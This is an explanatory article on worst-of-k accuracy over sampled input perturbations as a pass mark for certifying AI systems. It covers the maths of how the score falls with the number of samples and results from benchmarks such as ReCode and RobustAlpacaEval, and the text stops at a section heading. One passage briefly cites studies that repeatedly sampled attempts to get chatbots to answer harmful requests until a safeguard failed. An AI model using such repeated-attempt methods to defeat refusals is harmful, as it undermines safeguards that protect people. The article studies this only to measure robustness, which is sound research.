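# Worst-case accuracy over sampled perturbations as a certification threshold, and the effect of the number of samples

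## What is worst-case accuracy over sampled perturbations?

Worst-case accuracy over sampled perturbations measures how reliably an AI system answers correctly when small, harmless details of its input change. A tester takes each question or image in a test set, generates several random variations of it and runs the system on all of them. An input passes only if the system is right every time, and the score is the share of inputs that pass. Researchers have used scores of this type since at least 2017, at first on image classifiers and later on language models.

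Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs a system gets right, with each input tested only in its original form. Users may ask the same question with a typo or in different words. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that write code, includes an example in which CodeGen-16B-mono correctly completes a function called remove_lowercase but fails the same task when the function is named removeLowercase. If the test set had only the original spelling, the task would count as a success.

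### Perturbations and the procedure that draws them

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, such as a typo, a paraphrase, image noise or a slight rotation. The perturbation sampler is the procedure that draws random perturbations of an input, including its settings and any filter on its output. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark known as HELM, uses a simple sampler for text. This sampler turns everything into lowercase, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with probability 0.1 and replaces each space with one, two or three spaces. Running it twice on the same sentence will usually give two different texts. A tester who raises the misspelling probability to 0.3 has a different sampler and should expect a different score.

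The filters on perturbations matter as much as the settings. Before perturbing the description of a programming task, Wang and colleagues parse the code and protect the names of functions, variables and types, because changing one of those names in the description can garble the task.

A perturbation should preserve the meaning of the input, but a sampler can change it by accident. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, includes a hand check of 50 paraphrases from each of three language models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. For ReCode, five annotators rated a sample of perturbed prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of them. Changes in meaning lower a worst-case score more than an average, because one altered question is enough to fail the whole input. Some of the system's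 apparent weakness may therefore be a fault of the sampler.

### Counting by hand

The sampling budget, k, is the number of perturbations a tester draws for each test input. The tester can then count the results in two ways.

Suppose we sample k perturbations of each of n test inputs, and let c(i, j) be 1 if the system is right on perturbation j of input i and 0 if it is wrong. Average robustness is the mean of all n × k values, or the share of sampled perturbations on which the system is right. Worst-of-k accuracy is the mean of the smallest value for each input, or the share of inputs on which the system is right for all k perturbations.

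Suppose a system correctly handles five unperturbed inputs, A to E. The tester draws four perturbations of each.

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Right on draws 1 and 2? | Right on all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| B | right | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| C | right | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| D | right | right | wrong | right | yes | no |
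| E | wrong | right | right | wrong | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 5/5, or 100%. The system is right on 17 of the 20 perturbations, so average robustness is 85%. If the tester stops after two draws per input, only E has failed, and worst-of-2 accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. After four draws, both D and E have failed, and worst-of-4 accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. The system is the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from drawing more perturbations.

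With one sampled perturbation (k = 1), expected worst-of-k accuracy equals average robustness. The four columns taken one at a time give accuracies of 80%, 100%, 80% and 80%, and their mean is 85%.

Each input in the table has a failure probability, p, which is the chance that the system is wrong on a randomly drawn perturbation of that input. The tester never sees p directly. Input D failed once in four draws, which suggests a p of around 25%, though four draws are poor evidence for any exact value. Input A never failed. Its p may be zero, or it may be 5% and the tester happened not to draw a failing perturbation.

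### Why the score errs in the system's favour

A cautious buyer would like to know the true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the system is right for every perturbation the sampler could produce. Worst-of-k accuracy on the same inputs is at least this high in every run of the test, not just on average, because a system that is right on every possible perturbation of an input is right on any k of them. It can be higher, because the system can be right on k draws and wrong on the next.

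In the example, the true worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, because D and E have each failed at least once. It could be 0% if A, B and C would each fail on some variation that the four draws missed.

Testers can rarely try every possible perturbation. A sentence of twenty words has nineteen spaces, and HELM's rule of one to three characters per space allows more than a billion spacings (3 to the power 19), without counting misspellings. Small rotations and shifts of an image are easier to search. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) checked a grid of 775 combinations for each image. A standard classifier for ImageNet photos scored 47.83% on the worst of ten random draws and 31.42% on the full grid. Even the lower figure is optimistic, because the grid leaves out every angle between its points.

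The same bias affects any limited search for errors, whether random or clever. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. They point out that the error rate measured under any particular attack is only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and they found that the gap was large in practice. One defence that held 75% accuracy against its original test fell to zero under a stronger search. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a single failure proves that a system is not robust, but passing every test in a suite does not prove that it is.

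The guarantee assumes that the system gives the same answer to the same input each time. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so Wang and colleagues had their models always take the most probable next word. The bound also depends on the sampler. If the sampler sometimes changes the meaning of a question, the sampler's errors count against the system, and the measured score can fall below the system's accuracy over genuine perturbations.

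### Why testers use it

Worst-of-k sampling is attractive partly because, as Engstrom and colleagues note, it needs only the system's outputs on chosen inputs. Many stronger searches also need the model's internal parameters, which they use to follow the gradient of the loss and work out which small change would increase it most. Engineers call access to outputs alone black-box access, and it is often all that an outside tester gets. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers a third party who must certify a classifier that it can query but whose parameters it cannot see.

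Randomly sampled perturbations also need fewer queries than adversarial attacks and are more realistic. HELM leaves out adversarial attacks, which adapt each query to the system's earlier answers, because they would take too many queries in an evaluation of that size. Wang and colleagues add that it is hard to keep an attacker's changes natural. A typo drawn from a list of common typos is one a user might make.

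The main reason, though, is that an average can hide how failures are distributed. Suppose again that a system is wrong on 3 of 20 perturbations, four for each of five inputs. If all three errors fall on one input, worst-of-4 accuracy is 80%. If they fall on three different inputs, it is 40%. Average robustness is 85% in both cases, but in the second the system answers half as many inputs correctly under all four perturbations. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, make this case for chatbots, where an ordinary user will not test ten wordings to find one that works. They describe the worst result over a set of paraphrases as a gauge of the lower bound of a model's performance. That describes the aim fairly, but the worst result over eleven prompts is equal to or higher than the true lower bound, for the reason just given.

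### Does the original input count?

Published benchmarks differ on whether a system must also get the unperturbed input right. In the definition of worst-of-k accuracy above, the unperturbed input is not one of the k draws.

HELM always includes the original input in the worst case, so its robustness score can never exceed ordinary accuracy. ReCode leaves the original prompt out and reports the result on it separately as a baseline. For each type of change, Wang and colleagues draw five random versions of each prompt and require a correct program for all five. Cao and colleagues' RobustAlpacaEval includes the original query, taking the lowest score over it and ten paraphrases. That score is the estimated chance of beating an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge, so it is a worst case over prompts but not strictly an accuracy.

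Whether the original wording counts among the draws matters because systems do not always do best on it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that language models often fail on a question's original wording but succeed on paraphrases of it, as well as the other way round. Such a system can score higher under ReCode's rule than under HELM's, even with identical answers. The choice also affects the optimistic bound. HELM's sampler turns all text into lowercase, so it can never reproduce an original that contains capitals. A tester who adds that original to the draws must also add it to the definition of true worst-case accuracy, or the measured score could fall below the "true" one.

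The number of samples is also hard to compare across benchmarks. ReCode draws five samples for each type of change, and its score for task descriptions requires success on all draws of all ten types, for a total of fifty perturbed prompts. A reader who sees only "worst of five" would badly underestimate how strict the test is.

### From a score to a certificate

Benchmarks are mostly used to compare systems, while certification depends on whether a system meets specified requirements. The procedure for establishing this is called conformity assessment, and the European Union's AI Act prescribes one for high-risk AI systems. When a requirement is numerical, the assessor measures a score and compares it with a pass mark, the value the score must reach for the system to be certified. The certificate states in writing that the system met the requirements. Buyers and authorities rely on it without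 repeating the test, so they need the score to mean the same thing whoever measured it.

An optimistic score is a more serious problem in certification than in research, because a certificate based on it lets the product onto the market. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that, before any testing begins, the competent authority publicly set an acceptable failure probability for the whole range of conditions in which an AI system will operate. A limit can also be set for each input separately, as a tolerance τ, the largest failure probability that a rule accepts for that input. Both limits apply to a property of the system, whereas a worst-of-k accuracy score also depends on k, the number of perturbations the tester samples for each input.

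Suppose certification requires a worst-case accuracy of 75%. The five-input system above passes with a budget of k = 2 and fails with k = 4, so a manufacturer who may choose k would prefer 2. Writing k into the rule would remove that choice, but the result would still depend on which perturbations are drawn. A tester who had drawn those in columns 1 and 3 would have reported 60% for the same system at k = 2. Metrologists, who study measurement, call a measurement repeatable when one tester gets matching results under the same conditions, and reproducible when different testers do.

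A regulator considering this score therefore needs to know whether it can be used to set a pass mark at all, given that its value depends on the number of draws. The regulator also needs to know whether different testers will reach the same verdict if the rule fixes that number.

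## Why does the score fall as more perturbations are sampled?

Each extra perturbation gives the system another chance to fail on an input, and a single failure is enough for that input to count as failed. Adding perturbations to a finished test can therefore only lower the number of passing inputs or leave it unchanged. How quickly the number falls depends on the failure probability of each input.

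### The chance of passing every draw

If a system fails on a random perturbation of an input with probability p, it is right on all k independently drawn perturbations with probability (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.1, the system is right on one draw 90% of the time, on all ten draws 35% of the time, and on all fifty draws only 0.5% of the time.

Expected worst-of-k accuracy is the mean of (1 − p)^k over the test inputs, where p is the chance that one sampled perturbation makes the model fail on a given input. At k = 1 this is average robustness, the mean of 1 − p. Moving from k draws to k + 1 multiplies each input's term by 1 − p, which is never more than 1, so the mean cannot rise. The expected drop at this step is the mean of p(1 − p)^k, which is the expected share of inputs that survive k draws and fail on the next one. The drop shrinks as k grows because the inputs most likely to fail have mostly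 failed already, so the curve falls fastest at the start.

Researchers who test AI agents use the same formula. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, defines pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities. Worst-of-k accuracy is pessimistic in the same sense, since its expected value is never above average robustness, but it is optimistic as an estimate of true worst-case accuracy.

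Most of the published mathematics relevant to this score concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which researchers use to study how much a model gains from retries. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the problem is still unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of inputs that have not yet failed after k perturbations follows the same curve, with p as the chance that a single perturbation causes a failure, so results about the curve's shape apply to both.

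### A pass mark that depends on the budget

Systems A and B below are invented, and their scores are calculated from the formula, not measured in tests. For System A, 70% of test inputs never fail (p = 0), 20% fail on one perturbation in a hundred, 8% on one in ten, and 2% on one in two. The table shows how many percentage points each group contributes to the expected score.

| Share of inputs | p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
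|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Expected score** | | **98.0%** | **90.9%** | **77.3%** | **70.0%** |

With a pass mark of 85%, System A passes at k = 30, where its expected score is 85.1%, and fails at k = 31, where it is 84.95%. In an actual test the score also varies by chance, so the switch from pass to fail would be less sharp. The second draw lowers the expected score by 1.4 points, while the 101st lowers it by only 0.07 points.

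Most of the fall between k = 10 and k = 100 comes from the inputs with p = 0.01. A tester who drew ten perturbations of one of these inputs would see no failure 90% of the time.

Two systems with the same average robustness can differ in worst-of-k accuracy, as the five-input example showed, and a larger budget can widen the gap. System A has an average robustness of 98%. So does a system that always fails on 2% of inputs and never fails on the rest, and its worst-of-k accuracy is 98% at every budget. A system with p = 0.02 on every input also has an average robustness of 98%, but its expected score at k = 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Every system with an average robustness of 98% has an expected score between these two extremes, and System A's is 77.3%.

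Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that how an agent's chance of success varies across tasks depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. In a robustness test, it also depends on the perturbation sampler. System A's curve is therefore specific to the test set and sampler used, and harder inputs would produce a different curve for the same system.

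### How the budget can reverse a ranking

System B never fails on 88% of inputs, and on the other 12% it has p = 0.3.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98.0% | 90.9% | 77.3% |
| System B | 96.4% | 88.3% | 88.0% |

System A scores higher than System B up to k = 17, and B scores higher from k = 18 onwards. We would therefore expect only A to pass if a regulator set a pass mark of 90% with k = 10, and only B to pass if the mark were 85% with k = 100.

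The reversal happens because 30% of A's inputs can fail, but each does so under only a small share of perturbations, whereas the 12% of B's inputs that can fail do so under a large share. A few samples are enough to expose B's weak inputs, so its score soon stops falling. A's score keeps falling as further samples expose more of its weak inputs.

Researchers have seen a similar crossing in pass@k. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier finding that language models trained by reinforcement learning, with automatic answer checks as the reward, solve more problems than before at low k and fewer at high k. They attribute this to training pushing success probabilities apart, so that some problems become near-certain successes while others that the model used to solve occasionally become almost impossible. This raises the average success probability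 but reduces the number of problems the model can solve given enough tries. Pushing failure probabilities apart instead raises a worst-case score at high k, because an input with failure probability p = 0 passes however many perturbations are sampled.

The better system depends on the use. Someone who asks each question once, in random wording, should prefer A, which is wrong 2% of the time against 3.6% for B. Someone who needs the answer to a given question to be right however people phrase it should prefer B, which is fully reliable on 88% of inputs against 70% for A. On worst-of-k accuracy, A scores higher at k = 10 and B at k = 100, so if a pass mark doesn't state k, readers can't tell which of these users the certificate is for.

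### Doubling the budget is like doubling the failure probability

When the failure probability per draw, p, is small, an input's probability of surviving k draws, (1 − p)^k, is very close to e^(−pk). It therefore depends almost entirely on the product pk. For example, an input with p = 0.01 survives 100 draws with probability 36.6%, and an input with p = 0.001 survives 1,000 draws with probability 36.8%, because pk is 1 in both cases.

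Doubling the budget has exactly the same effect as replacing each input's failure probability p with 2p − p², because two draws both avoid a failure with probability (1 − p)² = 1 − (2p − p²). For p = 0.01 the replacement is 0.0199, almost double. For p = 0.5 it is 0.75, so the rule of thumb that doubling the budget doubles p is inaccurate for inputs that fail often. Those inputs usually fail within a few draws, so the inaccuracy matters little at a large budget.

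Suppose an update to System A doubles every failure probability, to 0.02, 0.2 and 1, so average robustness falls from 98% to 96%. The old version tested with k = 100 and the update tested with k = 50 both have an expected score of 77.3%. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the versions are equally robust, although the update fails twice as often.

Worst-of-k accuracy is roughly the share of inputs whose failure probability on a single draw, p, is below about 1/k. Nearly all inputs with p far above 1/k fail at least one of the k draws, while nearly all inputs with p far below 1/k pass every draw. The dividing line is near 10% at k = 10 and near 0.1% at k = 1,000. Fixing k therefore sets an approximate tolerance for failure, but the cutoff is not sharp, since an input with p equal to 1/k still passes all k draws more than a third of the time when k is large.

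### When the curve levels off

System A's score levels off at 70% because 70% of its inputs have p = 0. As k grows, (1 − p)^k stays at 1 for these inputs and shrinks towards zero for all others, so the expected score approaches the share of inputs with p = 0.

This limit equals the true worst-case accuracy when the sampler picks from a list of possible perturbations, each with a nonzero chance of being drawn. It can be higher when perturbations vary continuously. For example, if an image classifier fails on an input only at one exact angle of rotation, random draws will almost never include that angle, so the input has p = 0 even though a failing perturbation exists.

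An input that never fails in a test may still have a p above zero, like input A in the earlier example. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent tries, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An input that passes 100 draws may therefore have a failure probability of up to about 3%. In System A, about 37% of inputs with p = 0.01 would pass 100 draws and look the same as inputs that never fail.

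Randomness in the system's own output can also lower the score. If the output is not random, p is zero for any input where no perturbation makes the system wrong. But if a language model picks its words at random and can choose any word at each step, it has some chance, however small, of answering any input wrongly. No input then has p = 0, and the expected score falls towards zero as more perturbations are sampled. Developers often exclude the least likely words, which can make p zero again for some inputs.

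The ReCode tests take the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, but perhaps not all. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, list limited floating-point precision and the way servers handle many requests at once as other sources of variation.

The score may approach zero so slowly that testers don't notice. Suppose the 70% of System A's inputs assumed never to fail actually fail once in a million draws on average. The expected score is then 69.9% at k = 1,000 and 69.3% at k = 10,000, and a tester who stopped there would reasonably report that the curve had levelled off at about 70%. At a million draws the expected score is 26%, and at ten million it is practically zero.

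For a certifier, a flat stretch in the curve is therefore evidence about failures more common than about one in k, but only weak evidence about rarer ones. Whether the rarer failures matter depends on how many people will use the system and how bad a wrong answer would be.

### When the curve keeps falling

The score can also keep declining slowly, without levelling off or collapsing rapidly. This happens when many inputs have tiny failure probabilities of many different sizes. Each time the tester takes ten times as many samples, a new group of inputs starts to fail.

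In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), which is 50% at k = 1 and 10% at k = 9. Few real systems would be this bad, so the Beta distribution is a more useful model. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. A small a puts many inputs close to p = 0.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the mean of (1 − p)^k for this family in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For large k, it is proportional to k^(−a), which is a power law. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, average robustness is 90%, and the expected score is about 0.74 at k = 10, 0.59 at k = 100 and 0.47 at k = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws multiplies the score by about 0.79, so halving the score takes roughly 1,000 times as many draws. At a million draws, the score is about 0.24 and still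 falling.

The power law follows from the equivalence of p and k. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation for pass@k, which runs as follows for worst-of-k accuracy:

1. Suppose that for small p the density of inputs, meaning how thickly they are packed around a given value of p, is c × p^(a − 1), where c is a constant.
2. The expected score is the integral over p of (1 − p)^k times this density.
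3. Write z for the product p × k, so that p = z/k. For large k, the factor (1 − z/k)^k becomes e^(−z), which no longer contains k.
4. The density becomes c × z^(a − 1) × k^(1 − a), and the change of variable contributes a further factor of 1/k. Together these leave k^(−a) in front of the integral.
5. The remaining integral, of z^(a − 1) × e^(−z), is a fixed number known as the Gamma function of a. The score is therefore approximately c × Γ(a) × k^(−a).

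When many perturbations are sampled, the score's rate of decline depends only on the shape of the distribution near p = 0. Inputs with p = 0.3 or p = 0.6 affect the score only when few are sampled.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density near zero follows a power law, so does the average for large k, and that under mild conditions the reverse also holds. They tested this on repeated attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems, and on attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models to answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as (1 − p)^k predicts. The average over problems or requests followed a power law in most cases, because a small share of them had extremely low success probabilities.

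The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model for which at least one attempt succeeded on every request within the number allowed. It had no group of requests with very small p, and the share of requests it withstood fell faster than any power law. The harmful requests are the closer parallel to a robustness test, since an input counts as a failure as soon as one attempt succeeds. If refusal counts as the right answer, the share of requests the model has withstood after k attempts is a worst-of-k accuracy.

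According to Meir and colleagues, the exponent is more often below 1 than above it for the models and datasets studied so far. These exponents describe repeated attempts at solving problems, so they are only suggestive of how often a system fails under typos or paraphrases. If they also applied to perturbations, a certifier could expect the score to fall slowly for a long time, with no natural number of samples at which to stop.

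Fitting such a curve to a small test can be misleading for two reasons. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that some datasets follow no power law, and that where one exists it usually holds only for large k. Their example is the sum of two power laws. The one that starts higher and falls faster dominates at small k, and the slower one dominates at large k. A tester who fitted a line to the early part would predict a much steeper fall than the system would show.

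Extrapolating from System A's scores would be similarly misleading. Its score drops by 13.6 points from k = 10 to k = 100. If it dropped by the same amount for each further factor of ten, it would be about 64% at k = 1,000 and 50% at k = 10,000, but the true score is 70% at both.

### When the draws are not independent

All of these curves assume that the k draws are independent, and in practice they may not be. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) examines how pass^k changes when repeated trials share a hidden condition. The chance that every trial succeeds can change even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a system runs on a server that is in a good state on half of all days and a bad state on the other half. On a certain input, the system never fails in the good state and fails on 20% of perturbations in the bad state, so p averages 0.1. If the tester makes ten independent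 draws, each on a random day, the input passes all ten with probability 35%. If the tester makes all ten on one day, the probability is 55%.

The sampler can cause the same problem. If a language model writes ten paraphrases in a single reply, they may all have a similar style, and a system that handles one will probably handle the rest. Ten such paraphrases are a weaker test than ten independent ones, although both would be reported as k = 10. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes checking repeated trials by comparing the measured pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power k. If the measured value is much higher, the trials may not be independent.

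In a robustness test, the check works only for one input at a time. Across a test set, the gap is positive even when the draws are independent, because some inputs are harder than others. System A scored 90.9% at k = 10, compared with 0.98^10, or 81.7%.

### A finite list of perturbations

If a sampler can produce only a limited number of perturbations, a tester can work through them without repeating any (drawing without replacement). Engstrom and colleagues' grid, for example, has 775 combinations. They describe worst-of-k testing as moving from a random choice towards an exhaustive grid search as k increases.

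Suppose a classifier fails on exactly one of the 775 perturbations. If the tester draws without replacement, the chance of missing the failure after k draws is (775 − k)/775, which is 48% after 400 draws and zero after 775. If the tester draws with replacement, the chance is (1 − 1/775)^k, which is 60% after 400 draws and still 37% after 775, because many of the draws are repeats.

If m of the N perturbations in a list cause a failure, the chance of passing k draws without replacement is the number of ways to choose k of the N − m harmless perturbations, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all N. When k is much smaller than N, this is almost equal to (1 − p)^k, where p = m/N, but the approximation gets worse as k approaches N. Once the tester has used the whole list, worst-of-k accuracy equals true worst-case accuracy and cannot fall further, provided that the system always gives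 the same answer to the same input.

If a tester has drawn n perturbations of an input and the system was right on c of them, the number of ways to choose k from c, divided by the number of ways to choose k from n, is an unbiased estimate of the input's chance of passing k draws. *τ-bench* uses this estimate for pass^k. For the five inputs and four draws in the earlier example, it gives 85% for k = 1, 73.3% for k = 2, 65% for k = 3 and 60% for k = 4. The figure for k = 2 is the average over all six ways of picking two of the four columns. If a laboratory publishes its result for every draw, others can therefore estimate the score for any smaller number of draws without running the system again.

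The estimate does not extend to budgets larger than n, where a tester must either draw more perturbations or rely on a model. Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures and use it to predict pass@k at budgets far beyond the number of attempts per problem. Compared with results from 10,000 real attempts per problem, their predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods across their tests. A worst-case score at large budgets, though, depends mainly on how many inputs have p exactly 0, and a Beta distribution assumes there are none. A tester who fitted one to System A would therefore predict a score that eventually declines to zero, when the real floor is 70%.

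## How large is the fall in tested systems?

Measuring the fall requires scoring the same system on the same inputs with at least two different numbers of samples. Robustness benchmarks usually report results for a single number, so only a few published studies show how the score changes. Two of them reword prompts or edit code, one rotates and shifts images, and two give a language model the identical question many times. The systems in the three perturbation studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the shapes of their curves are now more useful than their absolute scores.

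### Eleven wordings of each query

The fullest curve comes from RobustAlpacaEval, which Cao and colleagues built from a condensed version of AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots. GPT-4 was asked for varied paraphrases and wrote ten of each request in a single reply, which people then checked and corrected. On average, turning one version into another takes a number of word edits equal to 72% of the text's length.

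Including the original wording, this gives eleven prompts per request. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model Meta released in 2023, the researchers found the worst score in every combination of n prompts and averaged these scores. The figure for two prompts is therefore an average over all 55 pairs.

| Prompts per request | Average worst score | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | |
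| 2 | 21.01 | 8.17 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 12.85 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 11.95 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 10.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 0.55 |

The model's score falls by 19.8 points, or 68%, when the number of prompts increases from one to eleven. With a pass mark of 10, it would pass when tested with nine prompts but fail with ten.

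These scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, where 50 means that the two models' answers are equally good, so they are not directly comparable with worst-of-k accuracy. Paraphrasing a single request can change its score by nearly the whole scale. When asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.9922 out of 1 on the original wording and 0.0005 on a paraphrase.

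The scoring method affects the shape of the curve. With right-or-wrong scoring, an input that has failed once can't lower the score any further. With a win rate, a request's worst score can still drop from 0.05 to 0.02, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the average even though the model still beats GPT-4 Turbo on that request. The score could therefore fall faster or slower in a right-or-wrong version of the same test.

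### Does the score converge quickly?

Cao and colleagues report that the worst score changes a lot at first and then levels off. They conclude that the scores "converge quickly" once there are enough paraphrases, and they chose ten as a compromise between cost and reliability. The drops in the table shrink from 8.17 points at the first step to 0.55 at the last.

Shrinking drops are weak evidence of convergence, because every curve of worst-case accuracy against k has them in expectation. The invented system with an expected score of 1/(k + 1) loses only 0.76 percentage points between k = 10 and k = 11, even though its expected score goes to zero as k grows.

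A better test is to double the number of prompts and measure the share of the score lost. If the curve is levelling off, that share should shrink towards zero. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it was 28% from one prompt to two, 27% from two to four, 27% from four to eight and 29% from five to ten. The formula 29.18 × n^(−0.46), where n is the number of prompts, matches all eleven values to within about 0.3 points, and the measured scores for nine, ten and eleven prompts lie slightly below it. This is the slow power-law decline described in the previous section, which has no floor above zero.

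If the pattern continued, the model would score about 6.8 on 22 prompts. This extrapolation is uncertain because all eleven rows come from the same eleven prompts, so an unlucky set would shift the whole curve. The last row is also a single combination, with no averaging over subsets. Finally, the paraphrases are not independent random draws, since GPT-4 generated them together with instructions to make them different.

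Ten paraphrases were enough to show that chatbots are sensitive to wording, which was the researchers' purpose, but too few to estimate where the score would end up. The last step alone removed 5.5% of the remaining score, so a certifier would be wrong to take "levels off" to mean that more samples would hardly change the score.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The same benchmark has results for seven models, but only at the two ends of the range. The first column of scores below is the average over all eleven prompts, which is the expected score for one prompt picked at random.

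| Model | Average score | Worst of eleven | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 31.04 | 8.73 | 72% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 | 9.38 | 68% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 | 4.83 | 80% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 21.82 | 4.22 | 81% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 19.96 | 5.44 | 73% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 | 5.42 | 72% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 15.27 | 4.42 | 71% |

The order of the systems changes, as it did for the invented Systems A and B. Gemma-1.1-7b-it is first on average and second on the worst of eleven. Mistral-7b-instruct goes from fourth to last, and ChatGPT from fifth to third. Some of these gaps are well under a point and Cao and colleagues give no error bars, so chance may account for part of the change in order. Mistral's drop is harder to attribute to chance, since it leads the smallest Gemma model by 6.5 points on average but is slightly behind it on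 the worst of eleven.

Attempts to identify the few wordings that cause trouble, so that a tester could test only those, did not work. The three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests, and across all seven models the overlap was close to zero. A predictor trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations did little better than chance at telling good wordings from bad. When four models were shown their own best and worst wordings for a request, they picked the better one between 50% and 59% of the time. The tester therefore has to sample wordings, and the number of samples affects the score.

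The researchers found one way to remove the fall. They had the model choose each word of its answer by averaging its predictions over all eleven wordings. The answer is then the same whichever wording the user typed, so the worst, average and best scores are identical. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.36 this way, slightly above its usual average, while Llama-2-13B-chat scored 17.26, well below its usual 23.97. The method takes several times as much computation. Because it uses all eleven wordings, the worst score cannot fall as more of them are sampled, and the result is poor evidence of how the model would score on a twelfth.

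### Edited coding tasks

ReCode scores each program as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2022, with one to ten random draws per type of perturbation. They measured the share of the model's unperturbed accuracy that it lost under perturbation, which equals one minus the ratio of worst-of-k accuracy to unperturbed accuracy. They published the results as a plot, without a table of values.

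The paper reports that accuracy losses grow with the number of sampled perturbations and start to level off when that number is large. Extra samples strengthen the test most for changes to the task description and to code syntax, which have more randomness and more possible variations. Because compute rises in proportion to the number of samples, the paper recommends five as a balance between compute and the strength of the test.

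All of the benchmark's main results use that budget. The table below gives CodeGen-16B-mono's accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. A problem counts as correct in a "worst of five" column only if the model solves it on every draw of every type of change in the category.

| What changes | HumanEval, unperturbed | HumanEval, worst of five | MBPP, unperturbed | MBPP, worst of five |
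|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The unperturbed scores in the last two rows are higher because those prompts already contain half of the solution. The table compares no perturbation with five draws, so it mixes the effect of perturbing the prompt with the effect of keeping the worst of several results. A pass mark has to account for the second effect, which only the plotted curves isolate.

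The number of draws also matters less than it seems for some types of change. Three of the ten ways that ReCode changes a task description always produce the same text from the same input: translation into German and back, rewriting in the past tense, and rewriting in the future tense. ReCode ran those once, so each task has 38 different prompts, not the fifty that five draws of ten types would imply. In the code-format category, five of the six types have no randomness, so extra draws can lower the score only through the sixth, which inserts blank lines at random places. If the code-format score stayed flat as draws increased, that would reflect how little the sampled changes vary and would not show that the model is robust to formatting.

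Adding types of change lowers the score just as adding draws does. Five draws of random spacing errors lower accuracy on HumanEval from 30.5% to 17.7%, and requiring success on all ten types lowers it to 12.8%. Inserting dead code alone, such as a loop that runs zero times, lowers accuracy from 54.9% to 15.9%, while each of the other five syntax changes on its own leaves it at 47% or higher. Adding those five to the dead-code test does not lower accuracy further. Dropping dead code from the sampler would change the result much more than going from five draws to ten.

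Five draws are a reasonable choice for comparing models, because the tenth draw takes as much compute as the second and exposes fewer new failures. They give weak support for a certificate, because a task that the model fails on one perturbation in twenty passes all five draws 77% of the time. Llama-2-70B-chat's score was 13.95 after five prompts and fell by a third after six more.

### Ten random draws against a full grid

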